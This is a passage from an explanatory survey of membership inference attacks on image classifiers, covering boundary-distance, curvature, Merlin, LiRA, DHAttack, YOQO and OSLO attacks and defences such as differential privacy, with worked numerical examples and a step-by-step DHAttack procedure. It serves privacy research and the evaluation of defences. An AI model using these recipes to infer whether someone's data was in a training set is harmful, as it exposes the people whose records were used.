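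In adversarial regularization, the developer trains the model alongside a membership classifier and penalizes the model whenever that classifier succeeds. In the experiments of Choquette-Choo and colleagues, this brought the score attack within 3 points of guessing but barely reduced the gap between training and test accuracy. Label-only attacks therefore still did much better than guessing, although they no longer beat the gap attack by more than 3 points. With stronger regularization, the model's test accuracy fell from 45% to as low as 20%.

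Only two of the defences they tried consistently reduced every kind of membership inference. One was differentially private training, which limits how much each example can contribute to a parameter update and adds random noise to the update. This guarantees that changing one training example multiplies the probability of obtaining any particular model by at most e^ε, for some chosen ε. If ε is small, the model is almost as likely to have come from training without the example, so no property of the model, including the boundary distance, can reveal much about membership. The other was a strong L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This keeps the weights small and makes the model less able to fit individual examples.

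Both defences greatly reduced accuracy, because the models also learned less of what would have helped them on new pictures. Differentially private training matched the accuracy of an undefended model only with an ε above 100. The guarantee then allows a factor of e^100, or about 10^43, so it gives no practical protection. Li and Zhang likewise found that strong penalties on the weights and strong differential privacy reduced the leak but considerably lowered accuracy.

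The loss of accuracy was smaller for models already trained on other data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer, a linear classifier, on part of CIFAR-10. None of their attacks then beat the gap attack. Combining this transfer learning with differential privacy gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy that they found.

### Li and Zhang's distance measurements

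Li and Zhang trained six models on each of four image datasets and numbered them M-0 to M-5, in order of decreasing training-set size. Smaller training sets led to more overfitting. The sizes ran from 3,000 images down to 100 for CIFAR-10, 7,000 to 2,000 for CIFAR-100, 600 to 100 for GTSRB (German traffic signs), and 350 to 100 for Face (photographs of 19 people).

On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, members had an average distance of 1.0755 and non-members 0.1102. Li and Zhang explain that when a model has memorized its training examples more thoroughly, its predictions on them are harder to change. The models trained on more data had smaller distances and smaller differences between the two groups.

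How the change to an image was measured made little difference, as long as the measure reflected its size. On the CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,000 images, the attack had an AUC of 0.896 with Euclidean distance and 0.903 with the largest change to any one pixel value. The AUC was 0.741 when the attack counted only how many values had changed.

Li and Zhang also tried a label-only attack that uses no perturbations. The attacker labels a set of images with the target model, trains an imitation of the target on them, and treats a low loss on the imitation as a sign of membership. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, this attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack.

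As a second measure of distance, they used the certified radius. This comes from work on classifiers that provably resist small perturbations. One adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of an example and records p₁, the share that receive the correct label, and p₂, the share that receive the most common wrong label. If p₁ is larger, the radius is

(s/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

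where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a two-class linear classifier, this is exactly the boundary distance. At the point (2, 1), noise with s = 0.5 leaves 97.7% of the labels correct and 2.3% wrong, so the radius is 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1.

For a network, the formula's guarantee applies to a separate "smoothed" classifier, which returns the most common label among the noisy copies. No perturbation smaller than the radius can change the smoothed label. Li and Zhang treat the radius as a lower bound on the original model's boundary distance, but the theorem they cite does not establish this, since the two classifiers can disagree. It is safer to read the radius as a measure of resistance to random noise. Each cell of the table gives the average for members, then for non-members.

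| Dataset | M-0 | M-1 | M-2 | M-3 | M-4 | M-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1392 / 0.1201 | 0.1866 / 0.1447 | 0.1398 / 0.1170 | 0.1808 / 0.1190 | 0.1036 / 0.1032 | 0.1814 / 0.0909 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0068 / 0.0033 | 0.0133 / 0.0079 | 0.0155 / 0.0079 | 0.0079 / 0.0074 | 0.0141 / 0.0116 | 0.0157 / 0.0080 |
| GTSRB | 0.0300 / 0.0210 | 0.0358 / 0.0215 | 0.0692 / 0.0463 | 0.0430 / 0.0348 | 0.0212 / 0.0176 | 0.0464 / 0.0385 |
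| Face | **0.0571 / 0.0607** | 0.0290 / 0.0190 | 0.0408 / 0.0313 | 0.1334 / 0.1143 | 0.0392 / 0.0292 | 0.1242 / 0.1110 |

Members have the larger average in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is the Face model with the most training data, where the non-members' average is slightly larger. This may be chance, since only 100 non-members were available for that collection. Li and Zhang also see the difference growing with overfitting, but the trend is uneven. The difference is almost zero for the CIFAR-10 model trained on 500 pictures but large for the models trained on 100 and 1,000.

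### How much the distance adds to the gap attack

Both groups assigned a distance of zero to every misclassified example, because no perturbation is needed to make the model wrong. The distance attack therefore includes the gap attack. An overfitted model misclassifies many non-members and few members, so members would have larger distances on average even if correctly classified members and non-members were equally far from the boundary.

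We can work out the size of this effect. Suppose the model classifies all its members correctly and misclassifies a share g of non-members, so that g is also the gap between training and test accuracy. Pick a random member and a random non-member. With probability g the non-member has a distance of zero, and the member has the larger distance automatically. Otherwise the model has classified both correctly, and the member has the larger distance with some probability a, which is the attack's AUC on correctly classified examples alone. Therefore

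AUC = g + (1 − g) × a.

If the distance added no information, a would be 0.5 and the AUC would still be 0.5 + g/2, which is 0.815 for a gap of 63 points.

*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) measured *a* directly by running the HopSkipJump attack on test sets with no misclassified pictures. The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts from the gap and the overall AUC.

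| Dataset | Training pictures | Accuracy gap | AUC, all pictures | AUC, correctly classified only | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 18 points | 0.698 | 0.629 | 0.632 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 24 points | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 28 points | 0.822 | 0.727 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 34 points | 0.784 | 0.672 | 0.673 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40,000 | 39 points | 0.809 | 0.693 | 0.687 |
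| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 42 points | 0.832 | 0.719 | 0.710 |

The attack is clearly weaker without the misclassified pictures, but it still does better than guessing. So correctly classified members tended to lie farther from the boundary than correctly classified non-members, as the max-margin argument predicts. This held for models trained on 50,000 pictures and for those trained on fewer.

The formula fits these measurements well enough to apply it to the 2020 results. For the CIFAR-10 model with 1,500 training images, Li and Zhang report an AUC of 0.875 for their distance attack and 0.705 for the gap attack. If that model classified all its members correctly, the accuracy gap was 41 points and a was about 0.79. For the corresponding Face model, with AUCs of 0.862 and 0.665, a is also about 0.79. On both models, using the distance improved considerably on the gap attack.

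The same calculation weakens some of Li and Zhang's other evidence. They argue that limiting the number of queries would not stop the attack, because it still had an AUC of 0.823 on the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model after 131 queries. The gap attack scored 0.815 on that model with a single query. This puts a at about 0.52, so the 131 queries revealed almost nothing beyond whether the label was right.

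The difference between the average distances of members (1.0755) and non-members (0.1102) also shrinks when misclassified non-members are excluded. The gap attack's AUC of 0.815 implies that this model misclassified about 63% of non-members. The published algorithm implies that these were included in the average with a distance of zero. If so, the other 37% had an average distance of about 0.30, and members were about 3.6 times as far from the boundary as correctly classified non-members, compared with almost ten times as far as non-members overall.

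The certified radii for this model may not show any difference of that kind. Members had twice the average radius of non-members, but an example that the smoothed classifier gets wrong has no positive radius and presumably counts as zero. If accuracy on non-members was still about 37% after smoothing, those zeros alone would cut their average by a factor of 2.7, more than the observed factor of two.

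In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' experiments, the gap attack reached 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the classifier must have had a 67-point gap between training and test accuracy. If it classified nearly all its members correctly, it classified only about a third of unseen pictures correctly, and the gap attack wrongly labels those pictures as members. The distance attack wrongly labelled about 24% of non-members as members, so it removed roughly 9 of the gap attack's 33 false positives per hundred non-members. On MNIST it removed about 9 of 94. It improved more on the gap attack on the Purchase records, where attack accuracy rose from 67.1% to 87.4%.

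Such a large gap was normal in this research at the time. Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately used the same training-set sizes as earlier work. They state that they wanted to show only that labels are enough for an attack where score attacks already succeed, and they left larger training sets to future research. The least overfitted classifier in Xu's table still has a gap of 18 points, compared with about 6 for the CIFAR-10 classifier that Jebreel and Sánchez trained.

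A more thorough search for the nearest boundary barely improved the attack. Xu repeated HopSkipJump with a starting picture from every other class and kept the shortest distance, because the ordinary version's errors might have hidden a sharper difference between members and non-members. For 93 of 200 pictures, the ordinary version's distance was more than 10% longer than the shortest one found. For correctly classified pictures, the more thorough search raised the AUC from 0.629 to 0.638 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.681 on CIFAR-100.

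The main obstacle was therefore the overlap between members' and non-members' distances. Li and colleagues call the assumption that members consistently have larger distances "somewhat idealized", because images vary so much that some non-members are as far from the decision boundary as members. A single threshold then misclassifies many of these non-members as members, which is why later work, including *OSLO* (2024) and Northeastern University's *Chameleon*, describes the early label-only attacks as weak or ineffective, particularly at low false positive rates.

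## Measured distances and loss surfaces around training and test images

The 2020 attacks estimated boundary distances from labels alone, mostly on classifiers that overfit badly. Researchers with full access to a model can instead use its gradients to estimate these distances and to study how the loss varies around each image. In several accurate classifiers, they found no difference between members' and non-members' distances to the boundary, although the loss around the two groups did differ.

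### Distances over the course of training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated distances to the decision boundary after every epoch with DeepFool, an algorithm for finding small perturbations that change a classifier's output label. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image. It estimates the distance to the boundary with each competing class by dividing the gap between the two classes' outputs by how steeply that gap changes with the input. It then steps to the nearest of these boundaries, makes a new linear approximation there, and repeats until the label changes.

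For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, one step moves the example (2, 1) to the nearest boundary point, (1.4, 0.2). For a network, the measured distance is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, as with HopSkipJump.

Mickisch and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On Fashion-MNIST, they averaged the distance to the decision boundary over 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images. Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then fell for the rest of training. The distances for training and test images followed the same course and did not differ significantly. They report the same trend on CIFAR-10 but leave those results to a later version of the paper.

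With 1,000 images in each group, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would usually have been visible. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, an attack based on a difference that small would have an AUC of only about 0.53.

These results contradict the idea that training pushes the boundary away from the training data, at least in the direction where the boundary is nearest. Lyu and Li found that robustness increased with longer training, but in their experiments too, robustness on training and test images changed together. Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains the shrinking distances, because the distances shrank even while test error was still falling.

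They also found that misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. For a misclassified image, they measured the distance to any change of label, whereas the 2020 attacks set this distance to zero. They attribute the finding to the loss penalizing mistakes, which makes training move the boundary toward misclassified images. Once the boundary has passed an image, the classifier labels it correctly, but the image is still close to the boundary.

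### Distances in more accurate classifiers

Rezaei and Liu tested a range of larger classifiers, most of them trained by other researchers, in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2021). Two of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The attacker had the model's parameters, unlimited queries and the true membership of up to 80% of the training and test images, and only had to determine the membership of the rest. This attacker has an advantage over one with shadow models because it learns from the target model itself.

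Rezaei and Liu first showed how earlier reporting had hidden false alarms. Many test sets contained five members for every non-member, so labeling everything a member was right 83.3% of the time. On such a set, an attack using the confidence scores of a CIFAR-100 classifier was right 87.7% of the time but wrongly labeled 65% of the non-members as members. Against another CIFAR-100 classifier, the attack's precision fell from 87% to 21% when Rezaei and Liu reversed the ratio to five non-members per member.

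To estimate distance, they repeatedly moved the image in the direction that raised the loss on its correct label fastest. When the predicted class changed, they searched between the last two points for the boundary. The table gives their results only for correctly classified images. Attack accuracy gives equal weight to members and non-members, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Classifier | Training / test accuracy | Attack accuracy | False-alarm rate | Average distance, members / non-members |
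|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.7% / 99.1% | 49.9% | 53.0% | 1.372 / 1.371 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 91.8% / 77.2% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 51.6 / 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.4% / 93.9% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 51.3 / 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 100% / 95.5% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 51.4 / 50.2 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 92.5% / 43.9% | 50.5% | 47.8% | 53.6 / 54.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 95.8% / 74.1% | 49.1% | 49.3% | 52.6 / 53.3 |
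| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% / 82.8% | 49.7% | 48.6% | 52.8 / 53.3 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 87.9% / 80.0% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 212.4 / 218.6 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 87.8% / 80.7% | 53.0% | 46.1% | 214.5 / 216.2 |

The attack did little better than guessing on every classifier. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, non-members had slightly larger average distances than members, though the differences were small compared with the variation between images.

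Rezaei and Liu conclude that the real difference is between correctly and wrongly classified images. Their confidence measurements support this. On the CIFAR-10 AlexNet, average confidence was 85% for members and 73% for non-members, but among correctly classified images it was 91% and 90%. Most of the overall gap therefore arose because the model misclassified a larger share of non-members.

The distance measurements support this conclusion only on MNIST, where correctly classified images had an average distance of 1.37 and misclassified ones about 0.01. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two groups had similar distances, contrary to what Mickisch and colleagues found on simpler images. The search method may be responsible. When the model misclassifies an image, raising the loss on the correct label moves the image away from the correct class, so the search can miss a nearby boundary.

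The similarity of these distances across networks is another reason to doubt them. The three CIFAR-10 networks have very different designs and accuracies, yet their average distances for members are 51.6, 51.3 and 51.4. Precise measurements would probably vary more. Rezaei and Liu say that a more accurate method might reveal more about membership.

They found a stronger signal in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how steeply the loss changes when the image changes. Their attack used seven summary statistics of this gradient. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, it was 70.2% accurate at inferring membership for correctly classified images, with a false-alarm rate of 6.1%, which implies that it found about 47% of the members. Its accuracy did not exceed 57% on any other classifier. Even so, the DenseNet result shows that the loss around an image can reveal membership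 when the estimated distance does not.

### Input loss curvature

Input loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the input moves a little. One common definition adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. This sum is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of all the second derivatives. If independent noise with a small standard deviation s changes every input value, the loss rises on average by about

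(s²/2) × curvature.

For logistic regression, the curvature is p(1 − p)||w||², where p is the confidence in the correct class. The table gives this curvature for the two points from the linear example, before and after doubling w and b.

| Point | Boundary distance | Curvature with w = (3, 4) | Curvature after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.0045 |
| (1.2, 0.6) | 0.2 | 4.9 | 10.5 |

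Doubling the weights does not move the decision boundary, but it lowers the loss curvature at the point where the model is confident and raises it at the point where the model is less confident. If the model is confident on most members and more often uncertain on non-members, weight growth alone can widen the difference in curvature between the two groups.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, observed this pattern in networks. They added up the squares of the Hessian's eigenvalues so that upward and downward bends would not cancel out. They estimated this sum by randomly changing every pixel value up or down by 0.001 and measuring how much the gradient changed.

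On CIFAR-100, the average curvature around training images rose until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20, and then fell. Curvature around validation images, which the network did not train on, kept rising throughout training. The same happened on ImageNet. Garg and colleagues attribute the fall to margin maximization, and illustrate it with a small network trained on 30 points in two dimensions. Once that network classified every training point correctly, further training widened the margin between class scores but barely moved the boundary, so the points' distances from it hardly changed. At very high confidence the loss is almost flat, so small changes to the input have little effect on it.

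Some training images have high curvature, however. Garg and colleagues studied the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 training images, meaning those for which training on the image most increases a network's chance of classifying it correctly. In every epoch, these images had higher curvature than the average training image. The images with the highest curvature were often atypical or mislabelled. In one training run, 36 of the top 60 belonged to pairs of duplicate images with conflicting labels. An attack that labels only low-curvature images as members would therefore tend to miss the most memorized ones.

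Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, gave a theoretical reason for the connection between curvature and memorization. Under assumptions about the stability and accuracy of training, they proved that an example's memorization is at most a multiple of its average curvature in models trained without it, plus a constant. The constant includes terms that grow with the size of the training set, so the bound may be loose, but in experiments they found a roughly linear relationship between curvature and memorization.

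In *Curvature Clues* (2024), Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy used curvature in a membership attack that needs only the model's scores. They estimated curvature by comparing the loss at four slightly altered copies of the image and averaging over many random alterations. On ImageNet, test images had higher curvature than training images on average, but the two distributions overlapped. The attack therefore used shadow models to estimate each image's expected curvature as a member and as a non-member.

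One version of the curvature attack had an AUC of 0.935 on CIFAR-100, 0.775 on ImageNet and 0.688 on CIFAR-10. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, which uses confidence, scored 0.889, 0.735 and 0.617 on the same datasets. The best competing attack on each dataset came closer, at 0.909, 0.765 and 0.673. Another version of the curvature attack did better at very low false positive rates but had a lower overall AUC.

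Ravikumar and colleagues also argue that curvature should reveal membership better than confidence once the training set is large enough. Their proof compares upper limits on the information in each signal and assumes both limits are exact, so the experiments are better evidence. On random subsets of CIFAR-100, the curvature attack with the higher AUC outperformed earlier attacks once the subset reached about 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images.

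### When noise raises the loss but leaves the label alone

Merlin, an attack by Jayaraman and colleagues, adds noise to an input repeatedly and counts how often the loss rises. It treats a high share of rises, called the Merlin ratio, as a sign of membership, and ignores the size of each change.

A linear classifier with two classes gives every example a Merlin ratio of 50%, because noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Merlin works only if training creates a local minimum of the loss around a member. For example, suppose an input moves by u along a line, where u can be positive or negative. Near a member, the score for the correct class is 6 − 1.5u², so it peaks at the member. Near a non-member, the score is 4 + 2u, which rises in one direction and falls in the other. The loss in both cases is ln(1 + e^(−score)).

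| Change in the input, u | Member's loss | Non-member's loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0036 | 0.0486 |
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0182 |
| +0.5 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |

Both examples have a boundary distance of 2, so these perturbations change neither label and a label-only attack can't tell the examples apart. The member's loss rises both times, while the non-member's rises once and falls once, so Merlin would identify the member correctly.

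A curvature attack, which looks for the opposite reaction, would also identify it correctly. Over the two perturbations, the loss rises by an average of 0.0011 for the member and 0.0095 for the non-member. The member's loss rises more often but by much less, so the member looks more sensitive to noise if one counts the rises and less sensitive if one measures their size.

Jayaraman and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and small neural networks. On the datasets of shopping and hospital records, these networks classified every training example correctly. The average Merlin ratio on the shopping records was 0.57 for members and 0.52 for non-members. On the hospital records it was 0.81 for members and 0.65 for non-members, so noise raised the loss of non-members much more often than the expected half of the time.

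Merlin was much worse than a simple loss threshold at telling members from non-members overall. With the best threshold for each attack, its accuracy on a balanced set of shopping records was about 60%, compared with 81% for the loss threshold. Merlin was more precise at its strictest setting, where about 93% of the records it labeled as members were members, while the loss threshold's precision never exceeded 73%. But at that setting Merlin found only about one member in a thousand.

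The loss threshold could not be made stricter because nearly 10% of the non-members had a loss of exactly zero. Very easy non-members can also look like local minima, so a combined attack called Morgan labels an example a member only if its Merlin ratio is high and its loss lies within a middle range, which excludes extremely low losses. With ten non-members for every member among the shopping records, Morgan found very few members, as Merlin did, but its precision was 97.5%, against 69.7% for Merlin and 21.2% for the loss threshold.

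On CIFAR-100, Merlin's best precision was 75.0%, barely above the loss threshold's 72.7%. The CIFAR-100 network classified only 48% of its training images correctly. Jayaraman and colleagues explain that its members still had a high loss, so they were not at local minima. Merlin can also fail when training has gone very far. On the shopping records, noise did not change the loss of some members at all, so their Merlin ratio was zero. An attack based on low curvature would treat the same flat loss as evidence of membership.

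### Why the distance measurements disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat misclassified images. The 2020 attacks gave them a distance of zero, while Rezaei and Liu analysed them separately. Setting those distances to zero would have produced an AUC of about 0.74 on Rezaei and Liu's CIFAR-100 AlexNet, which had a gap of 49 points between training and test accuracy, even if distance did not distinguish training from test images among those classified correctly. The AUC would have been only about 0.52 on their CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where the gap was less than 5 points.

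Overfitting also matters among correctly classified images. In Xu's experiments, the AUC on these images tended to be higher for models with smaller training sets and larger accuracy gaps. By contrast, the MNIST classifier of Mickisch and colleagues made almost no errors on either the training or the test images, so it is not surprising that they found no difference in distance.

But overfitting can't explain Rezaei and Liu's result on the CIFAR-100 AlexNet, where distance gave an accuracy of 50.5% on correctly classified images. Xu's CIFAR-100 models had smaller accuracy gaps, of 34 to 42 points, yet distance gave AUCs of 0.67 to 0.72 on such images. If the distances follow normal distributions with equal spread, these AUCs correspond to accuracies of about 62% to 66%. Rezaei and Liu searched for the boundary less carefully than Xu, which is a likely reason for the conflict. Distance probably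 carries some information about membership in badly overfitted classifiers. For accurate classifiers of complex photographs, Rezaei and Liu's measurements can't rule out a small difference that a better search would find.

It also matters whether a method looks for the nearest boundary or adds random noise. DeepFool and HopSkipJump search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, while Merlin and curvature combine many directions. In the hospital data, which has 6,000 features, Merlin's noise has a total length of about 0.77 but typically moves an example by only about 0.01 in any particular direction. An example 0.05 from a flat boundary would therefore almost always keep its label, even though the noise is many times longer than that distance.

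The worst direction may also depend little on the individual example. Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues, for instance, describe single perturbations that change the label of nearly every example. When members and non-members share such a weakness, their nearest boundaries can be equally close even though the loss around them differs in most other directions.

A more recent experiment also found little connection between closeness to the boundary and memorization. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) expected that a network would have to memorize training images near its boundary. They used DeepFool to alter 10 or 100 training images just enough to change a classifier's prediction, then included them in training with their original labels. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, the average curvature around the altered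 images differed from that around unaltered ones by at most 0.01. An attack's estimated probability that the altered images were members fell by 0.01 to 0.03. DeepFool's changes are so small that the altered images may have been almost as easy to learn as the originals.

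## Comparing an example's distance with and without training on it

A single distance threshold, like a loss threshold, does not separate membership from example difficulty, because an easy non-member can lie farther from the decision boundary than a hard member. Li and colleagues attribute the overlap between members' and non-members' distances to non-members with easily learned features.

The 2020 attacks rely on the claim that members need larger perturbations than non-members on average. *OSLO* distinguishes this from the claim that the same example needs a larger perturbation if the model trained on it than if the model did not.

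Adding an example to the training data of a max-margin linear classifier either increases the example's distance from the boundary or leaves it unchanged, as long as some linear classifier still separates the training classes. Distance here is negative if the example is misclassified. Suppose a classifier trained without the example has margin m, and the example lies at distance d from its boundary. If d is at least m, the boundary stays the same because it still has the largest possible margin. If d is positive but smaller than m, the old boundary has margin d on the enlarged training set. The new boundary's margin is therefore at least d, and so is the example's distance from it. If the old classifier got the example wrong, the new one gets it right. The leave-one-out table for the one-dimensional classifier shows the same pattern. The proof does not cover deep networks, where the claim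 has to rest on experiments.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Score-based attacks accounted for example difficulty before label-only ones did. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and recorded the loss on individual images, both from classifiers that had trained on the image and from those that had not. The images differed in their loss when left out of training and in how low training on them could bring it. A typical, easy image had a low loss either way. An unusual but easily fit image had a high loss when left out and a very low one when included, so its loss was a clear sign of membership.

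Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, makes this comparison for every example. The attacker trains shadow models on random halves of the available data, so that half of the models have trained on any given example. For that example, the attacker converts each model's confidence p in the correct class into the score

ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is roughly normally distributed across models. In logistic regression this score is the boundary distance multiplied by ||w||. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the example and another to the scores from models that did not. The evidence for membership is the target model's likelihood ratio, which is the density of its score under the "trained" distribution divided by the density under the "untrained" one. If both distributions are correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics guarantees that no other test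 based on this score finds more members at the same false positive rate.

For example, suppose an easy image has an average score of 7 with training and 6.5 without, and a hard image has averages of 3 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The target model gives the easy image a score of 7, or a confidence of 99.9%, and the hard image a score of 3, or 95.3%. A loss threshold ranks the easy image as the likelier member, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.13 for the easy image and about 3,000 for the hard one.

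Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack contributes on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%. Rescaling the loss and querying extra copies of the image raised the TPR of a plain loss threshold from zero to only 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. Comparing each image's loss with its average loss on models that had not trained on it raised the TPR to 1.3%, and the complete attack reached 8.4%. Merlin, which does not adjust for example difficulty, had a TPR of 0.0%.

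Average accuracy does not reflect most of this improvement. The simple comparison with the average untrained loss was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the loss threshold. Adjusting for difficulty mainly changes which examples the attacker labels as training members with the most confidence.

The same experiments suggest that overfitting only partly predicts risk. Some CIFAR-10 models with the same gap between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in how many members the attack found. The type of example also mattered. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images with random labels to the training set, the distributions with and without training on them were much farther apart than for ordinary images.

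LiRA requires the attacker to train new models for each new example. An offline version avoids this by using only models that have not trained on the example, which the attacker can prepare in advance. It rates the example by the probability that such a model would give it a lower score than the target does. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 7.1% of members on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks could work at such low false positive rates.

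### DHAttack: the same comparison with labels alone

DHAttack, by Li and colleagues, is in effect the offline version of LiRA with a boundary distance in place of the score. Instead of searching for the nearest boundary, it fades the picture toward a completely white image and records when the label changes. It works as follows:

1. Ask the target model to label a collection of similar images, 20,000 by default, and train 256 shadow models on these images and labels. The collection must not contain the example under test.
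2. For each shadow model, query the pictures x + (i/30) × (white − x) for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where x is the example. The distance is the first i at which the model's answer is no longer the correct label, or 30 if that never happens.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the 256 distances.
4. Measure the distance on the target model in the same way. The example's score is the probability that the normal distribution gives to smaller distances.

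The white image may lie in a direction where the boundary is far away, but this does not matter much because the attack measures every model in the same direction. Fixing the direction also reduces the number of queries needed to 30, compared with at least 1,000 for HopSkipJump. Li and colleagues chose white because it lies at the edge of the data, so nearly every picture changes class on the way there.

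The table works through the calculation for two invented images, with five shadow models instead of 256.

| | Easy non-member | Hard member |
|---|---|---|
| Distances on the shadow models | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Mean | 24 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Distance on the target model | 25 | 8 |
| Score | Φ(0.35) = 0.64 | Φ(2.12) = 0.98 |

The non-member is three times as far from the boundary as the member, but its distance is ordinary for that image. The member is farther from the boundary than it is on any shadow model, so the attack ranks the member higher.

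A score of 0.98 would still be too low for an attacker who wants very few false positives. If the normal distribution fitted perfectly, an FPR of 0.1% would require a score of 0.999, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The hard image would need a distance of at least 10 steps. The easy image would need almost 33, but the scale stops at 30, so the attacker could never identify it as a member at that FPR, even if it were one.

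The fit also depends on how closely the shadow models resemble the target. In the published algorithm, all 256 shadow models train on the same collection, so their distances vary only because of randomness in training. A target model trained on different images could also differ from them because of those images. Li and colleagues found that the attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker's images came from another source. Against a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 1.56% to 0.86%.

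### How much the comparison helps

Li and colleagues tested DHAttack against three attacks that use raw distance: the noise attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues and both groups' HopSkipJump attacks. The table shows the best result of the three for each measure.

| Target model | Accuracy gap | TPR at 0.1% FPR, raw distance | TPR at 0.1% FPR, DHAttack | AUC, raw distance | AUC, DHAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
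| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 24 points | 0.19% | 1.56% | 0.726 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 33 points | 0.17% | 2.58% | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 32 points | 0.18% | 2.93% | 0.702 | 0.750 |
| Traffic signs, MobileNetV2 | 8 points | 0.14% | 0.68% | 0.571 | 0.573 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-56 | 7 points | 0.12% | 0.16% | 0.563 | 0.560 |

On the CIFAR-10 models, DHAttack found 8 to 16 times as many members as the raw-distance attacks at the low false positive rate, while the AUC changed much less. If 1% of candidates were members, about 21% of the examples that DHAttack labels as members for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 would be members, compared with less than 2% for the raw-distance attacks. DHAttack still misses more than 97% of the members.

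The attack needs many shadow models because two training runs on the same data can put the boundary in different places, so a single model gives a poor estimate of an example's distance without training on it. When Li and colleagues subtracted the distance on one shadow model instead of fitting a distribution to 256, the TPR on VGG-16 fell from 1.56% to 0.32%.

The advantage is much less certain for the traffic-sign models, which overfit less. Their test sets contained only 1,500 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows one or two false positives. A TPR of 0.68% corresponds to about ten members, and 0.16% to two or three. The gap attack alone would have an AUC of about 0.54 on these models, so an AUC of 0.56 to 0.57 means that distance adds little. Comparing an example with itself controls for its difficulty, but doesn't help detect membership if training hardly moved the boundary.

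DHAttack was also less effective outside image classification. On the Purchase shopping records, it found 0.34% of members at 0.1% FPR, compared with 0.21% for the best raw-distance attack, and its AUC was slightly lower. The features in these records are all 0 or 1, so gradual steps toward a fixed record pass through values that no real record has. Li and colleagues regard this as the attack's main limitation.

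### Testing membership with a single query

Two other attacks do most of their computation on shadow models and query the target model only once. *You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces YOQO, which searches for an altered example whose label from the target model depends on whether the original was in the training data. It relies on what the paper calls the improvement area, the region around an example that changes class when the example is added to the training set. In the one-dimensional classifier, training on the point at 1 moves the boundary from 1.5 to 0, so the improvement area lies between them. A query at 0.75 gets a positive label only if the point was in the training data.

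In a network, the attacker can't see this area directly. Wu and colleagues train 16 pairs of shadow models, with only one model in each pair trained on the example. They then adjust a copy of the example by gradient descent until the models trained on the original tend to give the correct label and the others give their most likely wrong label. A version that takes less compute leaves out the models trained on the example and instead keeps the altered copy close to the original.

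In Wu and colleagues' tests, YOQO was about as accurate as a boundary attack that used more than 20,000 queries per example. But YOQO returns only a yes or no for each example, so the attacker can't set a stricter threshold to reduce false positives. For this reason, they did not report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

*OSLO* does allow that adjustment. The attacker trains several shadow models with different architectures and uses some of them to find a perturbation that causes a mistake. The attacker enlarges the perturbation until the other models' confidence in the correct class falls below a chosen limit. It should then be just large enough to fool a model that has not trained on the example. The attacker sends the perturbed example to the target model once and infers membership if the label is still correct. A lower confidence limit makes the perturbation larger,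 so examples that the target model still labels correctly are more likely to be members.

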